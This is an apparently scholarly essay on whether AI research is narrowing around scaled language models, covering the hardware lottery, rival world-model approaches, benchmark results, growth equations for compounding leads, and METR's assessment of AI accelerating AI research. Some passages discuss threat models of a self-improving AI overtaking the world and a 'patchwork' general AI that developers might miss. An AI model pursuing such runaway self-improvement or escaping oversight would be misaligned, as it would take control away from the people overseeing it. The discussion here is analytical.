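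*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) finds fewer papers on some topics in 2022–2024 than in the previous three years, including classical statistical inference, graph learning and the theory of fairness. I would not rely on the result for any single topic.

Khanbayov and Kurban, using a different sample, found steady growth in graph neural networks. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measures how much papers differ in vocabulary. It finds almost no change in physics and mathematics since 2022, but describes computer science as converging on deep learning and generative AI.

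All these studies count topics, and a topic is much smaller than a research programme. Computer vision and translation are separate topics even if both use the same kind of neural network. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, had no papers on large language models before 2020, and they are now among its ten most common subjects. The variety of topics can therefore rise while the variety of programmes falls, which may have happened between 2012 and 2017. The counts also miss unpublished work. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and disclosed least about the most capable ones.

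AI may narrow the field further as it takes over more of the research. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares ideas from AI agents with human papers in the same research areas, and finds that the agents' ideas covered 7.5% less ground. Agents running on different language models often explored overlapping ideas. The 7.5% gap is small, but it would matter more if most researchers took their ideas from such agents.

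### The hardware lottery

Researchers may be showing good judgement when they concentrate on the approach that works best, but an approach can work best for reasons that have little to do with its quality. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

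The process begins with a chip that happens to suit one kind of computation. Most of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix by a list of 1,000 numbers takes a million multiplications, and none depends on the result of another. An ordinary processor handles instructions largely in sequence and can fetch only a limited amount of data at a time. A graphics processor (GPU), developed for video games and animation, does many simple operations at once.

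The favoured method then improves. Researchers who moved their neural networks to GPUs could train deeper ones at far lower cost. Hooker gives the example of a Google team that used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Chip makers design for whichever method is in demand. Hooker estimates that developing a chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million, so a company needs a lasting use for it, and matrix multiplication was a safe choice. The AI researcher Andrew Ng recalls in *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO* (2026) that Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, turned the company towards deep learning "long before it was obvious to most people". Each new generation of chips runs neural networks faster, which attracts more researchers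 and customers.

Methods that need operations AI chips run poorly fall behind. Capsule networks, for example, were meant to help image recognition handle rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes the same risk for text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it, because chip designers optimise for transformers.

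Current hardware can distort comparisons between methods. Suppose that method B learns twice as much as method A from each calculation, but today's chips run B's calculations at a tenth of the speed. With the same chips and the same time, B makes a fifth of A's progress. A funder who looks only at the results will drop B, even though it makes better use of each calculation. A fair comparison would require knowing how B performs on chips designed for it, which nobody has built. Hooker admits that this makes the hardware lottery hard to prove in any particular case.

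The idea is also easy to overuse. Capsule networks may simply have been a poor design, and anyone whose method fails can blame the chips. Speed on existing machines is an advantage to someone who needs a working system this year, and *Beyond Moore's Law* points out that concentrating on what the hardware does well can speed up progress. Hooker's essay also warned that ever larger networks were bringing diminishing returns, citing an image model that nearly doubled in size and gained barely a percentage point in accuracy. Larger language models have since improved far more than that example suggested. But her account of how chips and methods reinforce each other does not depend on that warning, and the reinforcement is probably stronger now that there is much more money in AI chips.

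### Should the field have one goal?

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) extend Hooker's idea to research goals. They describe a "goal lottery", in which a field adopts a goal because of incentives or luck, even though it cannot justify that goal on scientific, engineering or social grounds. They think this has happened with artificial general intelligence.

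Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object mainly that the term "AGI" hides disagreement. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work, yet the company reportedly agreed with Microsoft that it would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A researcher who cares about education or the nature of intelligence has no reason to accept either definition. Vagueness also makes for bad science, because no experiment can clearly refute a claim about an undefined quality. And developers who promise a system for every purpose can put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals in many ways, spread computing power more evenly among these goals, and give other disciplines and affected communities a say in choosing them.

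Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that researchers should define AGI better. A Google DeepMind team had already proposed a scale of levels, similar to the one for self-driving cars, which makes some of the disagreements explicit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work might avoid the problems they describe. But they object that AGI is attractive because it promises a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with pluralism however carefully anyone defines AGI.

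A stronger reply is that general systems have often served specific goals better than specific research did. Machine translation was one of the largest subjects at ACL, peaking at 64 papers in 2019. The number of papers has been flat since 2022, while general language models have become very good translators, so people who wanted better translation benefited from research with a broader aim. The reply is weaker in fields with little data or no clear test of success, and it does not address the worry about who chooses the goals.

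A shared goal also leaves room for different methods. The projects in Wang's survey all aim at general intelligence but differ on nearly everything else. However, a single goal makes it easy to rank methods by how close they seem to reaching it, and funding tends to go to the highest-ranked one.

### The main rivals to scaled language models

Some critics of the leading approach have raised large sums. Yann LeCun of AMI Labs accepts that language models are useful but denies that they will lead to real intelligence. He told a Paris conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He believes an agent needs a world model to predict the consequences of its own actions.

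AMI's preferred design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In a video of a robot pushing a cup, a JEPA turns each frame x into a shorter list of numbers, s = f(x). It uses the current list and the robot's action a to predict the next list, g(s, a), and training reduces the gap between this prediction and the list for the frame that actually follows. The model can therefore leave out details that nobody could predict, whereas a model that predicts video must fill in every pixel, including the reflections on the cup. To plan, a JEPA predicts the results of possible actions in this compressed form and picks the actions whose results come closest to the goal. A known difficulty is that f could close the gap by giving every frame the same list, so the designers have to add something that keeps the lists different.

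AMI is privately funded and has so far mainly produced research. In June, Tech Times reported on preprints from LeCun's circle that gave theoretical support to JEPA but found current versions brittle. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports that in October LeCun and Randall Balestriero presented a small model that, they say, forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (NYU CDS, 2026) describes a world model, developed by LeCun and a New York University team, that adjusts while it is planning, for instance when an object turns out to be lighter than expected. These results are encouraging for the method, but none comes from a contest on shared terms like the 2012 contest that settled the argument over image recognition.

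Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, founded World Labs in San Francisco. She argues that language models learn the statistical structure of text but not that of space and time, which includes how light falls on a surface and how objects respond to force. World Labs is privately funded and announced about $1 billion of new investment in February 2026 from backers including the chip makers Nvidia and AMD.

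World Labs has more results to show than AMI. Its *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that builds three-dimensional scenes from photographs and generates up to a minute of video along a camera path that the user chooses. In one demonstration, Atlas produced an aerial view from a single photograph of a garden, with the garden shown correctly but made-up buildings around it. With two more photographs, it reproduced the whole scene accurately. World Labs reports that Atlas usually needs only two or three images and outperforms models that specialise in such reconstruction.

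Atlas differs less from language models than Li's argument might suggest. It is a transformer, and World Labs expects it to keep improving with more computing power, as language models have. According to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, AMI's Pascale Fung contends that JEPA has a structural advantage over generative world models, the kind World Labs builds. Both companies call what they are building a world model and share a criticism of language models, but they are pursuing different methods.

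State space models are a rival to the transformer. A transformer compares every piece of a text with every other piece, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. A state space model processes the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so twice the text takes only twice the work, but the summary may lose a detail that matters later. University researchers developed the best-known version, Mamba, in 2023, and venture capital now funds companies that build on it. Several firms, including IBM, have already begun to absorb the approach by combining Mamba layers with transformer layers in their language models.

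A more distant rival is program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits a few examples. François Chollet, a former Google engineer, co-founded the company Ndea in 2025 to combine this search with deep learning. He has argued that language models rely too heavily on patterns from their training data and adapt poorly to new problems.

Few published papers are about these rivals. Of 19,800 papers in 2025, Khanbayov and Kurban found 40 on world models and 42 on state space models. Both topics were growing about fourfold a year and met the two researchers' criteria for topics that may be about to take off. But of the 71 topics that met the same criteria in 2022, only 19 later tripled. All four rivals use neural networks, so the best-funded alternatives differ from the leading approach far less than expert systems differed from the perceptron.

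### Did language models stall?

Several of these critics expected language models to reach a limit. Louis Castricato left a doctorate on language models to found Overworld, which builds interactive game worlds. He told O'Brien in June 2026 that the field had "passed the point of doing real fundamental LLM research" and that only applications remained.

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of this view because Chollet, a sceptic, created the series it belongs to. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game, while the best AI models at the time scored under 1%.

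Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified both results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

The prediction of a stall was wrong on this test. The gap between Astra's two scores shows that the setup around a model matters a great deal, but even the lower score is far above the March results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had doubted whether the ARC tests do more good than harm, since a famous benchmark encourages developers to chase the score. Chasing the score may explain some of the rapid progress, but it cannot easily explain all of it, because a system that had memorised answers would struggle with games it had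 not seen.

Critics can still say that playing a game on a screen does not show an ability to act in the physical world. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, told O'Brien that chatbots cannot pick up a coffee mug, and ARC-AGI-3 does not test that. Critics can also point out that the models that succeeded were no longer simple text predictors, since developers had trained them by reinforcement learning to act and correct themselves. This helps the critics less than it seems to, because the leading programme adopted a method it had lacked and kept going. If the critics' remaining claim is about physical skill, tests on robots will eventually settle it.

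### Absorption at work: formal proof

Symbolic AI is a clearer case of absorption. One of its first programs, the Logic Theorist of 1956, proved theorems by applying explicit rules. Computer scientists and logicians later built proof checkers, in which people do most of the work of finding a proof and the program verifies each step. Robin Milner wrote an early one at Stanford's AI laboratory in 1972. The most popular today is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013.

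A language model can now do the part that Lean leaves to people. Suppose that it has to prove that 0 + n = n for every whole number n from 0 upwards. Lean defines addition by two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. The model proposes a proof by induction, and Lean returns two smaller goals:

- Show that 0 + 0 = 0. This follows from the first rule.
- Show that if 0 + k = k, then 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. The second rule turns the left side into (0 + k) + 1, which is k + 1 by assumption.

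If the model's proof contains a false step, Lean rejects it. Developers can therefore reward the model for every proof that Lean accepts and train it on millions of problems without a person marking the answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned this way. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, after experts had translated them into Lean. A companion system solved a fourth, and their combined score reached the silver-medal standard.

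AlphaProof also searches through a tree of possible steps, a technique that long predates deep learning. Klinger and colleagues had cited the same combination of search and deep learning in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a reason to keep developing older methods. Yet theorem proving lost share in their own figures, and a paper about a language model that writes Lean proofs would count towards the language model total in Khanbayov and Kurban's figures. Publication counts can therefore make a research programme look nearly abandoned when its tools have become essential to the dominant approach.

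Neural networks have largely taken over the job of choosing which step a program tries next, which symbolic researchers once handled by writing rules of thumb. The remaining symbolic part is exact checking, which neural networks do less reliably. Researchers had a tool for this when they needed it because mathematicians and software engineers had kept improving the proof assistant Lean for their own purposes, whether or not anyone still regarded it as a route to general intelligence.

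## The argument that one general system would displace its rivals

A general AI system might take over the kind of work that kept older research programmes alive, as proof checking did for part of symbolic AI. A company or government could also suppress its rivals outright, but displacement through success alone rests on four premises:

1. One system can do everything that the rival research programmes were for.
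2. A lead compounds, because a better system speeds up work on its successor.
3. Rivals cannot catch up by copying.
4. Funders and users abandon what is second best.

The premises about compounding and copying mostly concern which developers survive, while the other two matter more for research programmes.

### Can one system do everything the others were for?

The history of AI gives this premise some support. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers first built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at once, but progress then levelled off, and a cruder method that could use far more computing power overtook these programs. Many chess programmers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on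 a massive search through possible moves. In a speech recognition contest of the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's explanation is that computing gets exponentially cheaper, but over slightly longer than a typical research project. Researchers therefore plan for the machines they have, on which expert knowledge often helps.

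If Sutton is right, a programme that depends on hand-built expertise will probably lose in the end, even if it is ahead today. But he names two winning techniques, search and learning, and each can take many forms. LeCun's world models also learn from data, so the bitter lesson gives no reason to prefer language models to them. It is not clear that language models fit the lesson either. Sutton wanted agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on much of the world's text contains a great deal of what people have discovered. His examples also come from subjects with a clear score or plentiful data. Data on RNA structure is scarce, and traditional methods were still competitive there in 2024.

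There may also be no single ability for one system to be best at. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views that AI researchers hold, often without stating them. Realists think that intelligence is one capacity, which animals and machines have to different degrees. Pluralists about intelligence think that there are many capacities, which depend on a particular body and environment and have no common scale. A desert ant, for instance, finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This works on open sand but would fail in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. A realist would say that the ant and a forest animal solve the same problem differently, while a pluralist would say that they have different problems and that it makes no sense to ask which of them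 is more intelligent.

As language models get bigger, they improve smoothly on many kinds of task at once. Realists take this as a sign that one general ability is growing, and in 2023 a Microsoft team called GPT-4 an early and incomplete form of AGI. Pluralists think instead that developers have become good at optimising for their own tests. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had already warned in 2021 against treating such advances as first steps towards general intelligence, borrowing a comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be on its way to the moon.

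Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the realist view a formula. They defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π

where V is the agent's expected score in an environment μ and w is the weight of that environment. The sum runs over all environments. If one agent scores at least as well as another everywhere, it ranks higher whatever the weights are. Otherwise the ranking depends on them.

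Public rankings of AI models have the same structure and the same weakness. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives equal weight in its index to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. In November 2026 the index ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields that they consider most valuable for leading models, including chip design, law and trading. Astra came first, although it was bad at software engineering.

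The premise does not depend on who is right about intelligence, however. If one system beat every rival at every task, hospitals would buy it even if pluralists still denied that it was "more intelligent". Realism would not guarantee a single winner either. As Oldenburg and colleagues point out, a realist can accept that different systems are best under different limits on computing resources. The practical disagreement is about whether the leading systems have gaps that more training will not close. Pluralists' predictions of such gaps have held up badly on some tests, including ARC-AGI-3, but many gaps remain. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

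Mathematicians have raised a different objection. Language models can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, so the premise would be nearly true there if mathematics were only about solving problems. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, rejected this view of mathematics in a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Terence Tao, one of the 25, published on his blog (Tao, 2026). They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because whoever did it almost certainly had a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea, often for years, until a student could learn it from a textbook. An AI system can supply the answer without anyone doing the rest of this work. The signatories accept that AI could also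 improve understanding, but object to companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of mathematical understanding have changed before. For example, the classification of finite simple groups is thousands of pages long, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks a community could learn to interpret an AI system's proofs in the same way. He may be right, but somebody would have to pay for the interpreting, and the medallists worry that companies and the public will reward only the answers.

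The same could happen to an AI research programme that aims to explain how people think, if a rival system passed all the tests and funders looked only at the results. One system could therefore displace its rivals without doing everything they were meant to do, if funders believed it could.

### Does a lead compound?

Unlike most products, an AI system can help to build its successor. A simple equation describes the effect:

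dI/dt = aI^φ

Here I is a developer's AI capability, dI/dt is how fast it grows, and a stands for the developer's other advantages, such as staff and chips. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. It is high if better systems are much better researchers, and low if each new discovery is much harder than the last.

If a second developer has the same a and φ but is three months behind, it reaches every level of capability three months after the leader, however fast both are progressing. The table shows how much more capable the leader is at a given moment.

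| φ | How the leader grows | Leader's capability divided by the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | In proportion to t², where t is the time since it started | 1.78 after one year, 1.11 after five years |
| 1 | Exponentially, for example doubling every six months | 1.41 at all times |
| 2 | In proportion to 1/(T − t), where T is a fixed date | 1.25 twelve months before T, 4 one month before T |

The ratio shrinks towards 1 if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ equals 1, and grows without limit if φ is above 1. If φ = 2, the ratio is (T − t + 3)/(T − t), with time in months. Twelve months before T this is 15/12, or 1.25, which the follower might hardly notice. Three months before T the leader is twice as capable, and one month before T it is four times as capable. The formula gives an infinite capability at T, so it must stop being accurate some time earlier, but the lead could already be decisive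 by then.

A lead can also grow without any of this if the developers have unequal resources. Suppose φ = 1 and two developers start level, but one doubles its capability every six months and the other every eight. After two years the faster one has grown 16-fold and the slower one 8-fold, and the ratio keeps rising.

Limits on computing power weaken the effect, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a standard rule from economics in which research output is proportional to √(labour × computing power). With a fixed number of chips, four times as much labour only doubles the output. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that their labour grows as I². If chips were no obstacle and output were proportional to labour, φ would be 2. Under the square-root rule with fixed chips, output grows only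 as √(I²), or I, so φ is 1 and the ratio stops growing. If extra labour were useless without extra chips, φ would be 0 and the ratio would shrink.

But a leader that earns more from its better product can buy more chips, which raises its a. Scarce computing power can therefore prevent a runaway lead while still favouring the richest developer.

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up its own development is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR based it on 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in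 training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone would support a much weaker case, and that the acceleration is clear only with the unreleased ones. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning in full.

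Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra treats capability as the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms. Research improves only the algorithms, so they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Under the square-root rule, this takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

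In this kind of calculation, a steady pace means exponential growth, or φ = 1, so a doubled pace is consistent with φ above 1. But one doubling could also be a single jump. If Anthropic's staff learned to use good research agents during 2026, the company would have moved to a faster exponential path, which need not keep getting steeper. Another year of measurements would help distinguish the two explanations. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where some observers expected fully automated research and rapid acceleration, while others saw only a mundane extension of existing tools. METR's result makes the second view harder to defend, at least for well-defined tasks.

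The assessment is weaker evidence that Anthropic will leave its competitors behind, because it covers only one company and the others also use AI in their research. If all of them have doubled their pace, the lag between them may be unchanged or even shorter.

### Can rivals catch up by copying?

Anthropic told METR that it had removed evidence to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern makes sense only if competitors could use that information.

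The leading companies were close in late 2026. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's best model 58 points, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. Google took first place the next day with a new model. By 17 November, Artificial Analysis had that model at 60, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in first place and a new OpenAI model in second, which scored five points more than OpenAI's last. Google had closed an eight-point gap, and the lead had changed hands twice in three weeks. These scores cover only released models, however, and a company could be further ahead with one it has not released.

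SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a cycle. A leading laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, such as training models to reason at length. Other laboratories work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap, until the next advance. A developer can also copy a skill without repeating the research behind it by training its own model on a stronger model's answers, a shortcut called distillation.

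The followers include many open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned numbers for anyone to download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of how far the best of these trail the best closed models. The average lag was about three months in October 2025. For the period since January 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points on its own index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In autumn 2026 it found a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills and about seven months in a test that involves assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

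The autumn tests measured narrower skills than the earlier averages did, so these numbers do not necessarily show a widening gap. A British government institute had already estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills that August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Results from even one kind of test can be misleading. When Artificial Analysis replaced its index in October with a version based mostly on private questions, the open-weight gap rose from 3 points to 12, possibly because some developers had trained their models too closely to the public tests. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a study from the same month, found no visible tendency for closed models to pull away. The safest conclusion is that followers are months rather than years behind, as *International AI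 Safety Report 2026* (2026) also found in February.

A lag in months can still understate the difficulty of catching up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. Most estimates measure the first. If a follower is where the leader was four months ago, and the leader has doubled its pace over that time while the follower has not, the follower will need eight months to cover the same ground. If METR is right about Anthropic and its rivals have not sped up, measured lags will look reassuring for a while after the time needed to catch up has begun to grow.

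Chinese companies developed many of the open-weight models, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In the equation, these controls lower the follower's a. A laboratory subject to them can still learn about a method, but it has fewer chips for experiments, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined.

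Despite the controls, Chinese companies were close behind by mid-2026. In May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. This suggests that a developer short of chips can still copy most of what the leaders achieve. It does not refute Amodei, since the benchmarks did not test cyberattacks, and it cannot show how far Chinese companies would have got with unlimited chips. The shortage will probably matter more if progress comes to depend more on running vast numbers of AI systems that do research.

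So the evidence is mostly against the premise for developers, but it gives much less reason to think that rival research programmes would survive. The followers caught up by building language models in much the same way as the leaders. Copying can therefore keep a dozen companies in business while they all work on one approach, but it cannot preserve a different approach. If AMI Labs caught up with OpenAI by training an ordinary language model, the company would survive by giving up its alternative to language models.

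### Do funders and users abandon the second best?

Many users do not want the best model, or do not want it at its price. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that using the best model for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". Cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted programming costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek, a Chinese one. The study also reports that American firms are moving work to Chinese models to save money.

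Researchers also often use models that don't top the rankings. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines scientific papers that study or use language models. Of the papers from 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 44% used an open-weight one. Cost may be one reason, and another may be that scientists can modify an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

The developer of the best system can also sell cheap models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship until then, at roughly 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis. Rivals that compete on price are then safe only while they stay cheaper still or offer something else, such as downloadable weights. Some customers will also pay far more for a small advantage. A drug company looking for a new molecule, for example, has little reason to choose a weaker model to save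 a few dollars.

As with copying, most of these second-best systems are language models, so their survival shows that the market can support several developers but has little bearing on whether anyone will fund a different research programme. A programme that is years from a product has no customers and depends entirely on what funders expect of it, as American neural network research did in the 1960s. The billion-dollar investments in AMI Labs and World Labs suggest that today's investors are more willing to bet against the leading approach, but that approach has not yet produced a general AI system.

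A general system would also make its rivals cheaper to develop. AI agents could write a rival group's code, run its experiments and check its proofs. The savings would be greatest for groups that spend more of their budget on salaries than on computing power. If agents did the work of staff for a tenth of the price, a group that splits its budget equally between the two would cut its costs by 45%. A group that works on logic or theory and spends 90% on salaries would cut them by 81%.

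Cheaper research through AI agents is a good reason to doubt that rivals would have to stop, but it does not mean that funders would favour them, because the same agents also make work on the leading programme cheaper. A funder who wants the highest return will compare what an extra million dollars buys in each programme, and the leading one may still offer more. Cheaper research matters more to people who already believe in an alternative but could not afford to pursue it, such as a university group or a small foundation. A few such people kept neural network research going through two bad periods. People using research agents to pursue an alternative would still need to choose the direction themselves, because the agents' ideas tend to overlap heavily.

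### One winner, many services or a patchwork

Arguments about a single winner are older than language models. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the subject at length on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that one project could build an AI good enough to improve itself and overtake the rest of the world, perhaps very quickly. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each split atom causes, on average, slightly less than one more to split, and grows explosively if it causes slightly more than one. A small improvement to an AI could likewise have an enormous effect if it crossed a similar threshold.

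Hanson replied that growth has nearly always come from many people trading and borrowing one another's tools and ideas. Companies have often used their own inventions to make better inventions, but none has outgrown the world economy in this way. He also expected most of an AI's ability to come from a large body of detailed knowledge, which no single team could put together, rather than from a few deep insights about how to think.

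In terms of the growth equation, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about whose capability drives a project's progress. Yudkowsky thinks progress depends mainly on the project's own capability I, so the leader pulls away if φ is above 1. Hanson thinks it depends on what everyone has achieved. Suppose that two projects draw equally on a common pool, so that each grows at the rate a(I₁ + I₂)^φ. Both then gain the same amount as each other in any month, so the difference between them stays constant while the ratio of their capabilities falls towards 1, even if φ is 2. Hanson and Yudkowsky could therefore have agreed that AI progress would explode and still disagreed about whether one project would win, which depends on how much of a project's progress leaks out to the others.

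Events since 2008 have favoured Hanson on some points. Capable systems required huge investments and much of the text ever put online, and no project has yet got more than months ahead. Yudkowsky can point out that this knowledge went into single networks through one fairly simple training method, without specialists assembling it piece by piece. METR's findings are also his side's best evidence so far that AI can speed up research inside one company, though they do not yet show that the company keeps most of the gain.

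In 2019 the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed an alternative called comprehensive AI services. He saw AI research as a collection of tasks, such as designing networks, preparing data and testing results. Developers could automate each task with a separate system that does its job and stops. AI would then speed up its own development, as Yudkowsky expected, but without a single self-improving agent. People could eventually have a superhuman service for almost any task, including creating new services.

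Developers use AI for many bounded jobs of this sort, but general models have become better at some of them, such as translation, than the specialised systems were. Drexler's proposal can accommodate this if the same general model supplies many of the services, but then it offers little protection to rival systems. The proposal mainly concerns how people organise the work of AI, and one company's model could do all of that work even if it were divided into many parts.

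In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) build on Drexler's idea. They think general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general by itself. In their example of a financial report, one agent divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth runs code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results. A network that could do this across enough subjects would amount to a general AI system. There might be no clear date on which it arrived, so developers could miss it.

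Tomašev and colleagues expect a patchwork of AI systems mainly for economic reasons. The most powerful model costs too much for most tasks, so they expect businesses to use cheaper agents that are good enough, and software that sends each job to a suitable one. The popularity of cheap models in 2026 fits this well. The argument is weaker if the best models become cheap. They reply that specialised models might still cost slightly less, but a business that already had one reliable general system could reasonably accept the extra cost to avoid choosing, testing and connecting a dozen different agents.

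A patchwork also need not contain much variety. Tomašev and colleagues say the agents may be copies of one base model, and they count this as an advantage because copies are less likely to work against each other. Four copies of Gemini could produce the financial report just as well as agents from four companies, but then only Google would have a customer, rather than all four companies.

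## Why a research community gains from pursuing several approaches

If funders abandoned every other approach to pursue a general AI system, the loss would depend on what those approaches could still have achieved, which nobody can know in advance. But philosophers of science have worked out when a research community does and does not benefit from keeping some members on an approach that looks worse.

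Kitcher (1990) introduces the problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* with an example from chemistry. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced that theory. Kitcher imagines a day in 1787 when a single experiment shifts the evidence from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston to 49–51 against. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, they would all switch immediately. Each would be acting rationally, but someone who could assign chemists to theories would never move everyone at once over such a small change in the evidence.

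A research community can gain from pursuing a weaker theory even if none of its members believe it. A scientist can think a theory is probably false and still develop it, because somebody should and the others are working on its rival. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. They turned out to be right. Kitcher also thinks it was not a bad thing that Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston for so long, even though he was wrong.

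### Ten teams and two methods

Suppose that exactly one of two methods, A and B, can solve a problem. A is the right one with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Ten teams have a year to work on the problem, and each team using the right method succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others.

If n teams use the right method, the chance that they all fail is 0.8ⁿ. With n teams on A and the rest on B, the chance that somebody succeeds is therefore

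0.7(1 − 0.8ⁿ) + 0.3(1 − 0.8¹⁰⁻ⁿ)

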